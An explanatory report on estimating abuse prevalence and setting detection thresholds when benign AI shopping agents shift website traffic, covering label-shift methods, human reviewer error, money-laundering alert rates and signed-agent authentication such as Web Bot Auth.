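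One study tested six ways of estimating class shares on Amazon reviews, where the two classes were positive and negative. In one test, the share of positive reviews changed. In another, it stayed at 50%, but the classifier was trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Change from training to test data | Counting predicted classes | Averaging the scores | Rogan–Gladen | EM |
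|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share rose by 50 points | 16.7 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Electronics replaced by books, share unchanged | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

EM was the best of these methods under label shift and the worst when only the content changed. Case B is more like the content-change test, because its prevalence is constant and it has a new kind of benign session.

In another experiment, González and colleagues varied only the number of positive reviews from one product category. The methods that correct for a changed share got worse, while the two that make no correction improved, because the classifier's mistakes on one category happened to offset its general bias. The researchers concluded that corrections can do harm when the contents of a class change, and that no general method reliably identifies which kind of shift has occurred.

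### A new class without labels

When a new agent launches, a site has no labelled examples of it. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies this problem, using the arrival of a disease such as COVID-19 as motivation. Under open-set label shift, the proportions of the known classes may change while the examples within each class look the same as before, and the new data may contain one class that the old data lacked.

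Without a further assumption, the problem has no unique answer. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. In Case B, halving the true shares of abuse and people and counting the removed sessions as part of the new class gives 0.5% abuse, 34.5% people and a 65% new class that contains the agents, half of the abusers and half of the people. Total traffic looks exactly the same. The same construction works with any fraction, so unlabelled traffic cannot be used to determine how much of the abuse belongs in the new class.

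Garg and colleagues require a region of the data that contains no members of the new class and in which the known classes can be told apart. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two such regions can give different answers. One sufficient condition is that each known class has a region that contains only that class.

For an abuse detector, this means finding something that some abusers do and benign agents never do. Suppose 30% of abusive sessions on the invented site try more than five cards, and no benign session does. If 0.3% of today's sessions try that many, the prevalence of abuse is 0.3% / 30%, or 1%, however many benign agents there are. Flags don't meet the condition because benign agents get flagged too. Dividing the flag share by recall gives 7.245% / 90%, or 8.05%, which is only an upper limit on prevalence.

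Their method, PULSE, applies this idea in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the old labelled data. For each known class, estimate its share of the new data from the cases that the classifier assigns to it most confidently.
2. Resample the old data so that the known classes have the same relative shares as in the new data.
3. Estimate how much of the new data the resampled old data cannot account for, and train a second classifier to recognise that remainder. In each training round, leave out the new cases that look most like old ones.
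4. Combine the two classifiers.

In tests on seven datasets of images, text and medical data, the new class made up 22% to 64% of the cases. PULSE's estimates of its share were off by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points on average, and were the best in most tests. On one set of object images, PULSE classified 86.1% of cases correctly, compared with 67.1% for a classifier that had no category for the new class. These are good results for large classes, but on the invented site an error of one point would equal the entire share of abuse.

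PULSE also requires that the most confident cases for each known class contain almost no cases from other classes, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and colleagues allow the classes to overlap everywhere. They assume that the log of the ratio between any two classes' densities is a linear function of chosen features, as in logistic regression. In a simulation where a new class had a 40% share, their estimates were off by at most 1% of the true shares, while PULSE's were off by between 4% and 12.5%. The simulated data satisfied their assumption exactly, which favours their method.

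Another test used real data on 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range hidden during training. Both methods estimated that range's share well, at 41.4% for the proposed method and 38.8% for PULSE against a true 40%. But PULSE estimated two of the known ranges at 36.8% and 11.2% when each was 20%. An accurate estimate of how many agents have arrived therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of abuse.

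Another approach treats the unfamiliar cases as contamination. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) develops estimators meant to tolerate contaminated data, outliers and departures from label shift. In Case B, the contamination would be 30 times as large as the class the operator wants to measure.

### Relaxed, sparse and factorizable joint shift

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) weaken the label-shift assumption in *RLSbench*. Under their relaxed label shift, class shares can change freely and the contents of each class can change by a limited amount. They tested 13 popular methods for adapting a classifier to unlabelled data on 560 pairs of old and new datasets. Most did worse than an unadapted classifier when class shares changed severely.

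The researchers added two steps. They balanced the classes during training, using the model's own guesses for the unlabelled data, and then reweighted the finished classifier by the estimated class shares. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the shares changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when they did not. The estimates of the shares still relied on label-shift methods whose assumptions the data violated. Garg and colleagues say it is an open question why these methods sometimes work anyway. Their success depended on how the contents of the classes had changed.

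Even a small change in the contents of benign traffic can matter when abuse is rare. If the hypothetical site's false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, only two in a thousand benign sessions would be classified differently, but the estimated prevalence of abuse would rise from 1% to 1.22%.

Sparse joint shift instead limits how many features can change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) assumes that the class shares and a few features shift together, and that all other features keep the same distribution once the class and the shifted features are known. Its example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, departures have risen in some states and fallen in others, but within each state the customers who leave look the same as before.

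Unlabelled data are enough to identify the change if the features that have not shifted differ enough between classes. Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, searches for weights that depend on only a few features and make the old data match the new. They tested it on COVID-19 test records, raising the share of positive results from 40% to 80% among older people and from 40% to 50% among younger ones. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated the change at 16.7 points, the label-shift method BBSE at 26.3, and a method that assumes covariate shift at 1.6.

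SEES had a smaller advantage over BBSE on real changes. On employment data from different US states, the typical error in estimating a change in accuracy was 2.9 points for SEES and 5.2 for BBSE. On insurance data from different years, one version of SEES had a smaller error than BBSE (1.7 against 2.1) and the other had a slightly larger one (2.2). SEES was also slightly worse than BBSE under pure label shift. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) points out inconsistencies in the proposed algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

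An abuse detector would meet the sparse condition only if its features identified agents reliably. Suppose the feature that shifts is whether a visitor has a data-centre address. Benign visitors with such addresses used to be mostly people on company networks or VPNs, who move a mouse. Many are now agents that don't use a mouse, so mouse movement has changed even among benign visitors with data-centre addresses.

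*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses a broader model that amounts to label shift followed by covariate shift. Unlabelled data alone don't determine the change uniquely under this model, and Case B doesn't fit it. Under the model, the ratio of an output's frequency in abuse to its frequency in benign traffic can change only by the same factor for every output. In Case B, that ratio falls from 180 to 14 for flags and rises from 0.101 to 0.107 for everything else.

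### Telling more abuse from different benign traffic

If abuse on the invented site really had risen to 7.5%, the queue would be exactly as long as in Case B, but other measurements would be very different.

| Measurement | Abuse has risen to 7.5% | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Sessions that look automated | 1.1% | 21.4% |
| Sessions that try more than five cards | 2.3% | 0.3% |
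| Abusive sessions in a random sample of 50 flags | about 47 | about 6 |
| Abusive sessions missed each day | about 7,500 | 1,000 |

An operator who sees the flag share rise can check these in order of speed:

1. **Compare the estimates from different outputs.** Under label shift, the Rogan–Gladen formula should give the same prevalence whichever output the team counts. In Case A, all three outputs give 0.77%. In Case B, flags give 7.5%, passes give 28.5% and "looks automated" gives an impossible 279%.
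2. **Count something that only abusers do,** such as trying many cards. If its share of traffic is stable while flags multiply, the benign class has probably changed. Abusers may also have changed their methods, so a stable count is not proof.
3. **Look for an outside cause.** The team can compare the start of the rise with product launches, browser updates and its own policy changes. A study of breast cancer subtypes, *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), found that when one group's labelling standard had no place for a class, the tested statistical procedures did not reveal the problem. The researchers had to rely on the documentation. A log that records only "abusive" and "benign" has no place for agents.
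4. **Release a random sample of flagged cases** and find out whether they were abusive. Fifty cases are enough to separate 93.6% from 12.4%.
5. **Wait for complaints about missed abuse.** They are slow, but benign agents seldom cause them.

*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) turns the first check into a formal test. The test finds the mixture of old abusive and old benign scores closest to today's scores, then uses simulation to check whether the remaining gap could be due to chance. On a large site, the size of that gap is again a better guide than its statistical significance.

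Their test will miss the problem if new benign visitors score exactly as abusers used to, because some mixture will still fit perfectly. In Case B with such agents, the formula would estimate abuse at 31%, and every output would be consistent with that estimate. Only labels could reveal the error. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) likewise notes that detecting label shift requires true labels from before and after the change.

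The team needs a larger sample when there are few agents. If only 10,000 agents have replaced people, true precision is 56.6% and the correction predicts 68.9%. The team would need about 250 released cases to tell the two figures apart reliably.

### Correcting, labelling or retraining

If the outputs agree and the released sample matches the predicted precision, the shares have probably changed and the team can correct its scores. If the outputs disagree but the team has recent labels for agents, it can use the three-class method, as long as it remeasures the agents' column whenever the mix of agents changes. Otherwise, it is safer to suspend the automatic correction and keep the last prevalence estimate based on labels until new labels arrive.

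Averaging the estimate from unlabelled traffic with one from a few new labels may do little to correct it when label shift doesn't hold. Vaz and colleagues combined the two using 10 to 50 labels, giving more weight to whichever estimate had the smaller expected error. This cut the error by about 30% when the two errors were similar, but their formula for expected error assumes label shift. On a site with a million sessions a day, the 7.5% estimate would appear very precise, so the average would give almost no weight to the labels that contradict it. Fifty randomly chosen sessions would also be too few at a prevalence of 1%, since most such samples contain no more than one abusive session.

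Label-shift correction can't separate abusers from agents that get the same score, even when its estimate of the abuse rate is correct. If precision is still too low after the correction, the team has to retrain the detector on labelled examples of agents and, if possible, add features that distinguish them from abusers, such as the number of cards tried.

Retraining is also necessary after a policy change that moves agents from the abusive class to the benign one. González and colleagues call this concept shift and see no way to handle it without a new learning phase. The team may already have the training data it needs, because it can relabel old agent sessions that it recorded as abuse only because of the previous policy.

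In Case B, a week of 1% random release yields about 630 abusive sessions, 4,200 agents and 245 people. Before training, the team should weight these sessions and add unflagged ones. Otherwise, the new model would learn that almost every benign visitor is an agent.

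## Setting thresholds and staffing human review

A retrained model gives better scores, but the operator still has to choose how high a score must be before the site acts on it. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how many cases reviewers can check.

### The cost-based threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a benign session and C_FN the cost of letting an abusive one through. If a session has a probability p of being abusive, blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and letting it through costs p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

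p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The blocking threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Suppose a wrongly blocked session costs the invented site $20 in lost profit and lost future custom, and an abusive session costs $50, as before. The site should then block any session whose probability of abuse is above 20/70, or 28.6%, even though some of those sessions are more likely to be benign than abusive.

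*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general rule that also counts the costs and benefits of correct decisions. In its card-payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment above 15% and a $1,000 payment above 3.8%. A single threshold for all amounts will be too strict for small payments or too lenient for large ones.

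Elkan also warned that people often measure costs from different starting points. If a shop counts a $10 profit margin both as a cost of blocking a good order and as a benefit of approving it, its threshold for blocking orders will be too high.

The rule compares costs with a probability, so it works only with calibrated scores. One version of the detector scores flagged sessions at 64.5% and all others at 0.1%. Before the agents arrived, blocking every flagged session prevented $450,000 of abuse a day and cost $99,000 in wrong blocks. In Case B, flagged sessions still score 64.5%, although only 12.4% of them are abusive. Blocking them still prevents $450,000 of abuse a day, but wrong blocks now cost $1,269,000, so the site would be $819,000 a day worse off than if it let everyone through.

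Some models rank cases well but give poor probabilities. Elkan's example is the naive Bayes classifier, whose scores tend to be too close to 0 or 1. He suggested finding the right cut-off for such a model from data. To do this, an operator can sort the weighted random pass-through sample into score bands, measure precision in each band and block only the bands where precision is above 28.6%.

Teams also build costs into the training data by changing the mix of cases. By Elkan's formula, the invented site could give each benign case a weight of 0.4, so that an output of 50% would correspond to a true probability of 28.6%. Elkan argued that changing the mix has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. This is also easier to maintain, because when costs change, a team can set a new threshold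 without retraining.

### When a review pays for itself

Human review adds a third option. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour and takes three minutes per session, each review costs $2. We assume for now that reviewers are always right. Letting a session through costs $50 × p on average, so review is cheaper when p is above 4%. Blocking costs $20 × (1 − p) on average, so review is cheaper when p is below 90%. The site should let sessions below 4% through, review those from 4% to 90%, and block the rest.

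A review is most valuable when the probability of abuse is 28.6%, where automatically blocking or allowing the traffic would cost $14.29 on average. At 95%, blocking automatically costs only $1 on average. A queue that puts the highest scores first therefore uses reviewers' time on cases that the site could safely block automatically.

In Case B the average flag has a 12.4% chance of being abusive, so reviewing it is worth the cost. Each day, checking all 72,450 flags would cost about $145,000 and prevent $450,000 of abuse. The difficulty is finding the staff, because the work rises from about 700 hours a day to about 3,600. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day on cases, the site needs 518 reviewers, up from 100.

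### Working with a fixed number of reviewers

Suppose the site keeps its 100 reviewers, who can check 14,000 cases a day. That used to cover the whole queue, and they found all 9,000 abusive sessions in it. If they now review a random 14,000 flagged sessions a day, they find about 1,740 of the 10,000 abusive sessions on the site. The other 58,450 flagged sessions need an automatic decision. Allowing them all would let in about 7,260 abusive sessions, and blocking them all would turn away about 51,200 legitimate customers or their agents.

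The next table compares ways to use the same 14,000 reviews. The assumptions are invented, and reviewers are still always right.

| Option | Assumption | Abusive sessions found |
|---|---|---|
| Review at random | None | 1,740 |
| Raise the threshold | The detector now flags 60% of abuse, 0.1% of people and 2.4% of agents | 6,000 |
| Review the highest scores first | The scores are the same as in the row above | 6,000 |
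| Group cases by operator | Twenty operators account for 48,000 flagged agent sessions, none of them abusive | 4,050 |
| Automate the first pass | Software clears 80% of benign flags and wrongly clears 5% of abusive ones | 5,640 |
| Hire 418 more reviewers | They check every flag | 9,000 |

Raising the threshold and reviewing the highest scores first give the same result because reviewers see almost the same sessions. But a higher threshold lets the other sessions, about 58,500, through without a flag, while a ranked queue keeps them on a list. Of these, 3,000 (5.1%) are abusive, which is too few to justify blocking them all at these costs but enough to justify a review whenever staff are free. The operator can also hold or restrict the listed sessions in the meantime.

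When reviewers work through a queue ranked by score, they never reach the lower scores, so an abuser who learns to score just below the cut-off can get through every day. Setting aside some reviews for a random sample reduces that risk.

Grouping flags by operator works because one cloud service may produce thousands of nearly identical flags. In the table, reviewers check 150 sessions from each of the 20 operators, or 3,000 in all. If they find no abuse in an operator's sample, that operator's true abuse rate is below about 2% at 95% confidence, less than the 4% needed for a review to pay for itself. The site can then release that operator's other flagged sessions. Reviewers have 11,000 reviews left for the remaining 24,450 flags.

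The operator must base the groups on evidence that abusers can't easily copy. The attack on the online marketplace showed that an agent's name is not enough. Abusers can also rent the same cloud browsers as everyone else. Reviewers should therefore keep sampling a group after clearing it, and the site should not release a session that shows other signs of abuse, such as trying many cards.

Automating the first pass helps only if the software has evidence that the detector lacks, such as the customer's order history. Without such evidence, automation would have much the same effect as raising the threshold.

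### How rare abuse affects reviewers' judgement

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the formula for precision applies to them as it does to a detector. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) studied 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. The employees were shown real alarms from their own workplace. In 83% of cases they correctly decided whether the alarm indicated a real problem, but they could rarely give a correct reason for their decision.

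Twelve people at one centre is a small sample, but the figure illustrates how much reviewer error can matter. Suppose the invented site's reviewers correctly judge 83% of abusive cases and 83% of benign ones. Before the agents arrived, 90% of the cases they confirmed as abusive would have been abusive, compared with 41% in Case B. If they reviewed 14,000 random cases in Case B, they would catch about 1,440 abusive sessions and wrongly confirm about 2,080 benign ones as abusive.

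This assumes that the rarity of abuse doesn't affect reviewers' accuracy, but psychologists have found that people's accuracy depends on how rare their targets are. In Case B, the share of abusive cases in the review queue falls from more than half to about one in eight.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in images that somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also appears in a mobile game in which players screen luggage. In about 200 million rounds, players found 92% of the more common items but only 27% of the rarest, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be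 Missed*.

The effect seems to come mainly from how much evidence people require before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches with targets in 1% to 30% of images and searches with targets in 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence to report one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. Professionals such as radiologists showed no reliably different shift from novices. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower. The researchers could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

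*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the effect in office work. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job that involved personal information, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person in that group faced only three attacks, so the experiment gives little information about any one person's miss rate. Sawyer and Hancock concluded that better automatic filtering can make people worse at catching the remaining attacks by making attacks rarer.

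That conclusion applies to software that lowers the abusive share of the queue by removing abuse. Removing benign cases raises that share, and the automated first pass in the table of options raises it from 12.4% to 40.3%.

Feedback can change the direction of reviewers' errors. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people shifted further towards missing targets when they learned after every image whether they had been right. In some classification experiments without feedback, people broadened a category as it became rarer, including items they would earlier have left out. A reviewer who seldom sees real abuse and never learns whether their decisions were right might similarly start to treat odd but harmless agents as abusive.

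Fraud reviewers usually hear about missed fraud far more often than about wrong blocks. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many cancers. Fraud teams may therefore block too much, but nobody seems to have tested this with benign agents. An operator can check whether its reviewers do this by adding cases already known to be abusive or benign to their queue.

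Known cases may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, and telling the students so after each answer, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without making more false reports. In another experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the added displays.

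Reviewers who see planted examples of last year's card testing may therefore get no better at spotting this year's scraping. At the experiment's ratio of one planted case in six, the invented site would also spend about 2,300 of its 14,000 daily reviews on cases it had already solved. A smaller share may be enough, but these experiments did not establish how small.

Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Studies disagree about whether having two people check each image helps. Even if it does, a site whose reviewers are already overloaded probably can't double-check every case.

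### What security analysts say about false alarms

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The title comes from an analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team had to look at them anyway.

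Most of those alarms were what one analyst called benign triggers, in which the rule had correctly found its pattern but the activity was legitimate. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, in which nothing relevant had happened. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name included "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the SOC could not turn the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

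When a rule flags a benign agent for filling in a form within half a second, the detection is correct, and the mistake is treating that speed as abuse. Reviewers could record the difference if they had separate verdicts for "the detector misread the session" and "automated but legitimate". The team could then fix the faulty measurements behind the first verdict and change the rule's weight in response to the second.

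Analysts also told Alahmadi and colleagues that they needed to know the environment they were monitoring. One SOC investigated a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that coworkers had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. A fraud team can lose days in the same way when a consumer agent launches, so reviewers need prompt notice of new agents and of changes to the site's policy.

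Interviewees at companies that monitor other firms' networks passed too many alarms to clients because they feared seeming incompetent or incurring fines. Staff may also learn to ignore alarms, as Axelsson predicted. Before customers' card data was stolen from the US retailer Target in 2013, a new detection tool had found the malware and staff in Bangalore had alerted headquarters, where nobody acted on the alarm. Security staff had also disabled the tool's option to delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues explain that many SOCs likewise avoid automatic action because false alarms have led them to distrust the tools.

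### Money-laundering alerts

Banks have worked with mostly false alerts for years. The law requires them to monitor customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the authorities. According to the Columbia SIPA white paper *Detecting Financial Crimes*, about 90% to 95% of the alerts from most monitoring systems are false.

Official figures for how often alerts lead to reports vary widely because they count from different stages of review. FinCEN (2020), the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, assumed that banks file a report on 42% of the alerts they turn into cases when it estimated their reporting burden. That figure came from a bank trade group's paper, according to Sidley's *FinCEN looks to financial industry for comment on burden imposed* (2020). In an example from the US Government Accountability Office, one large community bank reviewed about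 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports, according to Napier AI, which sells compliance software. The bank filed reports on 15% of its investigations but only 0.13% of its alerts.

An auditor should therefore ask whether a precision figure covers all flags or only those that remained after a first review. Even the lower figures are not true precision, because a report records a suspicion and a decision not to file one doesn't prove that the customer was innocent.

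A bank can rationally accept a high share of false alerts. If it chose its threshold by comparing costs, precision of 5% to 10% would mean that it regards a missed case as at least 9 to 19 times as costly as a needless alert. That could be reasonable if regulators punish missed cases more than wasted effort. US agencies have proposed changing those incentives. Under the proposal, banks would direct their resources towards higher-risk customers, and supervisors would focus on significant or systemic failures instead of isolated ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

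A survey quoted in *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, from the US financial trade association SIFMA, found that banks spend 21.41 hours on each report they file, while FinCEN estimates 1.98. Both the survey and SIFMA represent the banks' side. FinCEN's 2020 estimate left out the work of reviewing alerts and turning them into cases, which may explain some of the gap.

### Evidence on automating the first pass

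Many banks gave the volume of false alerts as their main reason for adopting AI to monitor for financial crime, according to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA, 2024). The HKMA said that banks using AI turned a higher share of alerts into reports to the authorities with no loss of effectiveness, but it gave no figures for either claim. By November 2025, more than 30% of the institutions it supervises were using AI for this purpose, and it expected more than 80% to do so within two years, according to Timothy Loh LLP's *HKMA Supporting Artificial Intelligence Adoption in AML/CFT* (2025).

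In Google Cloud's *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, HSBC reported that Google's system produced 60% fewer alerts than the bank's old one and found two to four times as much suspicious activity. If both figures count the same kind of case, each alert became five to ten times as likely to lead to something suspicious. The post is on Google's own blog and doesn't explain how HSBC, its customer, measured the figures.

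Hand-written rules that are wrong nine times out of ten are also easier to improve on than a good model. A bank has far more information about a customer than a website has about a visitor who has not logged in. An operator should expect smaller gains for anonymous browsing than for payments or logged-in accounts.

Radiology offers a closer parallel to clearing benign flags automatically. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reviews software that separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones without a radiologist. Between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, so doctors spend most of their time on normal images. On a website, the equivalent software would release flagged sessions that it classifies as harmless with high confidence, and reviewers would check a random sample of those sessions.

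Software that advises reviewers without deciding for them carries a different risk. Research summarised in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* suggests that radiologists rely too much on the marks a computer places on suspicious areas. The effect is particularly strong when the marks appear before the doctor has made an initial judgement. A fraud team that uses an AI assistant could therefore have reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the assistant's. That takes longer per case, so it may suit difficult cases better than the whole queue.

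### Choosing what to do after a flag

Blocking is only one response to a flag, and the harm from a false positive depends on the response. A response that barely inconveniences a person may stop an agent completely.

| Action | Harm to a wrongly flagged person | Harm to a wrongly flagged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Loses the purchase or access, but can complain | The task fails, and its user may never learn why |
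| Challenge, such as a CAPTCHA or a code | Loses a little time; some people give up | Often the same as a block, unless the agent can hand over to its user |
| Delay, such as holding an order for a day | Waits, which matters for tickets or urgent goods | The agent may treat the delay as a failure and order again or go elsewhere |
| Limit, such as a cap on order value | Notices only if the task exceeds the limit | The same, though the agent may keep retrying |
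| Let through and refund victims later | None | None |

The last option shifts the burden to the site and to the victims of abuse. It can work for a disputed payment, but a refund doesn't undo the theft of personal data or an account takeover.

Roberta Del Monte Radford of Airbnb proposes reserving extra checks for the 1% of traffic that proves risky (quoted in Krauss, 2026, *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026*). Stripe's tool for doing this asks for extra authentication only when a payment looks unusual, and Krauss, who works at Stripe, reports that fraud on eligible transactions fell by more than 30%. That figure doesn't measure how many legitimate purchases failed at the extra step. In Case B the detector flags 7.2% of sessions, so a site that challenged every flagged session would already be far above 1%, and most of the sessions it challenged would be agents.

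The next table assigns invented costs to each action. The challenge prevents 80% of the loss from abuse, but it leads 5% of people to give up and stops every agent. The delay prevents 70%, because it gives the customer time to confirm or cancel the order in their own account. The limit prevents 60%.

| Action on every flagged session | Cost per abusive session | Per benign person | Per benign agent | Daily cost before agents | Daily cost in Case B |
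|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | $50 | $0 | $0 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Block | $0 | $20 | $20 | $99,000 | $1,269,000 |
| Challenge | $10 | $1 | $20 | $94,950 | $1,293,450 |
| Delay | $15 | $3 | $3 | $149,850 | $325,350 |
| Limit | $20 | $2 | $2 | $189,900 | $306,900 |

Challenging flagged sessions was the cheapest action before agents became common, but it is the most expensive in Case B. Delays and limits now cost the least, and the difference between them is too small to matter when the figures are invented. If precision dropped below 7.9%, a delay would cost more than letting every flagged session through, so the operator has to repeat the calculation as the traffic changes. A site that can tell some of its agents from people could challenge people and delay agents' orders.

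A delay also gives the site time to gather more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studied how long a company should wait before acting on an alarm when few users are attackers. It derived an optimal waiting time and a simpler rule that approximates it. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than common policies such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting suits an order that has not yet shipped, but it can be dangerous for a password change, because a thief could empty the account in the meantime.

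Permanent actions need much stronger evidence than temporary ones. The GAO estimated that 80% of banks in communities along the US border with Mexico had closed customer accounts over money-laundering concerns (*GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations*, ABA Banking Journal, 2018). Customers there were more likely to deal in cash, which is a sign of laundering but also an ordinary way to run a business. The region has a high risk of money laundering, so some of those closures were probably justified. If a shopping site closed an account because an agent triggered a rule, the customer would lose their order history, stored credit and future access, while holding the one order would delay it by a day.

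## Handling agents that identify themselves

In Case B, the best response to a flag depends on whether the visitor is a person or an agent, and the site usually has to guess. Some agent makers now prove which company sent a request, so a site can exclude those sessions from the general detector and measure them separately.

### Names and published addresses

Most bots that identify themselves do so in the user-agent string, a line of text that accompanies each request and names the software. Anyone can copy a name, so careful site owners also check where the request came from. Google published a method for checking its search crawler. The site looks up the hostname registered to the visitor's internet address, then looks up that hostname's address and confirms that it matches the visitor's. The practitioner guide *Verify an AI Agent* (2026) says this method worked for a decade, but it requires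 every operator to control fixed addresses. An agent that runs on customers' laptops or in rented cloud browsers can't meet that requirement.

Many operators publish lists of their IP addresses. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that these lists are weak evidence of identity. An address on a cloud platform belongs to the platform, and little connects it to the company renting the machine. An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may carry a bad reputation from earlier owners. It could instead share a secret password with each site, but this is impractical with more than a few sites.

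### Signed requests

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their document defines Web Bot Auth, the main protocol for signing automated requests:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It uses the private key to make signatures and keeps it secret. Anyone can use the public key to check them.
2. It publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own domain.
3. For each request, the agent signs selected parts, such as the site's name and the page, along with the times at which the signature was created and expires. It attaches the signature and the location of the key.
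4. The site, or a network company such as Cloudflare in front of it, fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
5. The site applies its own policy for that operator.

Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* prints the headers of a real request from Operator, an early OpenAI agent. The signature covered the site, the page, the type of request and the location of the key, and it expired after an hour. Because it covered the site's name, a dishonest site that received the request could not have used it to pose as OpenAI at another site. Someone who captured the request could still have sent it to the same page again within the hour, unless the site recorded the random number in each signature and refused repeats. If an agent signs only the site's name, a captured signature works for any page and type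 of request on that site until it expires.

Checking a signature can have several results, and Meunier and Major advise sites to keep them apart.

| Result | Possible causes | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The signature, key and times are all valid | Put the session in that operator's group, with its own limits and error rates |
| Invalid | A forgery, an expired signature, or a proxy that rewrote part of the request | Ignore the claimed identity, score the session as usual and log the failure |
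| Unverified | The operator's key server is down, or the key is unknown | Score the session as usual |
| No signature | The visitor is a person, an agent that doesn't sign, or an abuser | Score the session as usual |

A site that blocks every unverified request will lock out all of an operator's agents whenever that operator's key server fails. *Verify an AI Agent* recommends that sites spend the first month blocking nothing and logging the name the agent claimed, the result of the verification check, the operator and what the site did.

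A valid signature doesn't automatically improve a visitor's bot score. Lee notes in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare always gives its own signed browser service a score of 1, which means the traffic is almost certainly automated. The score is correct, but a shop that blocks low scores will keep turning away signed agents until someone adds an exception.

### Payment credentials

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in October 2025, uses agents' signatures at checkout. SEON's *Why Agentic Checkout Moves Retail Fraud Detection Back to the Identity Layer* explains that a merchant can use the signature to confirm which agent is asking and that it operates under agreed rules. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from Stripe and OpenAI, also sets rules for purchases between agents and merchants.

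Payment tokens such as Stripe's add evidence that an agent has permission to pay. A scoped token works only within set limits, such as one seller, a maximum amount and a short time, so a thief gets far less from stealing one than from stealing a card number.

None of these credentials shows that the customer is honest. SEON, which sells fraud detection based on customers' identities, points out that an agent with a valid signature will pass the protocol's checks even when acting for a fraudster with a stolen identity. A thief who has taken over a customer's account with an agent maker could also approve a token that looks normal to the shop.

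### Standards and adoption

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on signed bots. According to the charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the group planned to submit its main standard for approval in April 2026 and operating advice in August. It is behind schedule, because Meunier and Major's document became an official working-group draft only on September 1 and had not been submitted for approval by then. The document's details may still change.

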